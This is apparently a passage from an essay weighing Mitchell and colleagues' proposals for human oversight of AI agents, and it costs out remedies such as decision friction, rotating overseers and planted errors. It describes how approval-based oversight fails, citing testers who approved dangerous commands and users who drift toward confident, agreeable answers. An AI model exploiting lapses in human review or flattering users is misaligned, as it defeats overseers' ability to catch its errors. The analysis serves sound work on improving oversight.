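Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think that the effects on thinking are modest and that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for users to judge, while an agent prompts them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also point to growing numbers of people who report trouble staying attentive, and argue that agents are changing too quickly for users to adjust.

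The distinction between results and actions is a good one. The personal reports are weaker evidence, because people who find supervision tedious may still do it well. People can also adapt in opposite ways. Experienced Claude Code users learned to interrupt the agent more often, while the students in the app store experiment learned to ignore warnings.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, and several of their proposals are improvements to software. But these would not solve the whole problem. A user has to be alert to benefit from an explanation, and no interface can replace rest for someone who has been approving actions for six hours. An explanation can also be wrong or make the user trust the agent too much.

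The last objection is that developers will train AI systems to do what people want, so close oversight will become unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen and that safety rules require oversight now. They add that training on users' preferences cannot replace oversight if users prefer confident, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. This reply is strong against training on approvals alone but weaker against a developer who measures harm separately. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something close to that when they ask for independent checks on approval data.

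### What the remedies would cost

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies and recommend combining several, but they do not test any or say how much time the remedies would take. The table covers four of the main ones. Its last column is an illustration, partly based on Bainbridge's figures.

| Remedy | Related research | Possible cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction, such as recording one's own decision before seeing the agent's | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions and writing | 20 seconds on each of 10 important decisions, about 3 minutes a day |
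| Rotating overseers | Studies of rest breaks and of moving tasks between people and automation | A 15-minute handover for every half-hour of watching, 50% more staff time |
| Separating the overseer from the person who benefits | No test cited | A second person's time for each review |
| Practice without the agent | Studies of short returns to manual control | One task in ten by hand, a tenth of the time the agent saves |

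Friction has the best evidence of reducing over-reliance, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early signs that users dislike systems that use it. The kind of friction also matters. Extra clicks did little to stop people who had decided to ignore a browser warning, whereas recording a decision first requires users to think about the content. Someone who asks an agent for a navy sweater under $100 has in effect already recorded her decision. If the agent picks a black one, the approval screen could help her notice by showing her request next to the order.

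The half-hour limit on attention is a reason to rotate overseers, but each one needs time to catch up before taking over. If catching up takes 15 minutes, an hour of oversight in half-hour shifts requires an hour and a half of work. If it takes 30 minutes, the total is two hours. This could be worthwhile for a system that controls a power station but excessive for one that files newsletters.

Separating the roles removes one temptation, since the person who wants the job finished no longer approves the steps. But a colleague who approves them instead may not know what the user asked for, and may want to get back to her own work. Anthropic's paid testers had nothing to gain from the commands they reviewed and still approved most of the dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues would also require overseers to have the right expertise and to gain something from overseeing well.

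Bainbridge also suggested practice without automation, with operators controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or using a simulator. Practicing without an agent uses some of the time it saves. If a report takes three hours by hand and one hour with an agent, using the agent for ten reports saves 20 hours. Writing one of the ten by hand reduces the saving to 18 hours.

Nobody knows whether one report in ten is enough. In a separate experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, people alternated every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the computer. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. This suggests that short breaks do little harm, but skills may still fade if the computer does the task for a year.

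Rotation and separate reviewers mostly need an employer to organise them. A person supervising an agent on her own phone is both the user and the overseer, and no one will relieve her after half an hour. For her, the remedies have to be built into the product, such as fewer prompts for harmless actions and a pause before serious ones.

An employer who adopts any of these remedies also has to check whether it works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people take to review actions and how often they refuse them, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A falling refusal rate is also ambiguous, as it was for Claude Code.

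Planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, gives a clearer answer. Someone who misses them could get a break or more training. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised, so the planted errors would have to be rare. But rare errors provide little information about any one person. If a reviewer gets one a week and catches eight in ten weeks, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.
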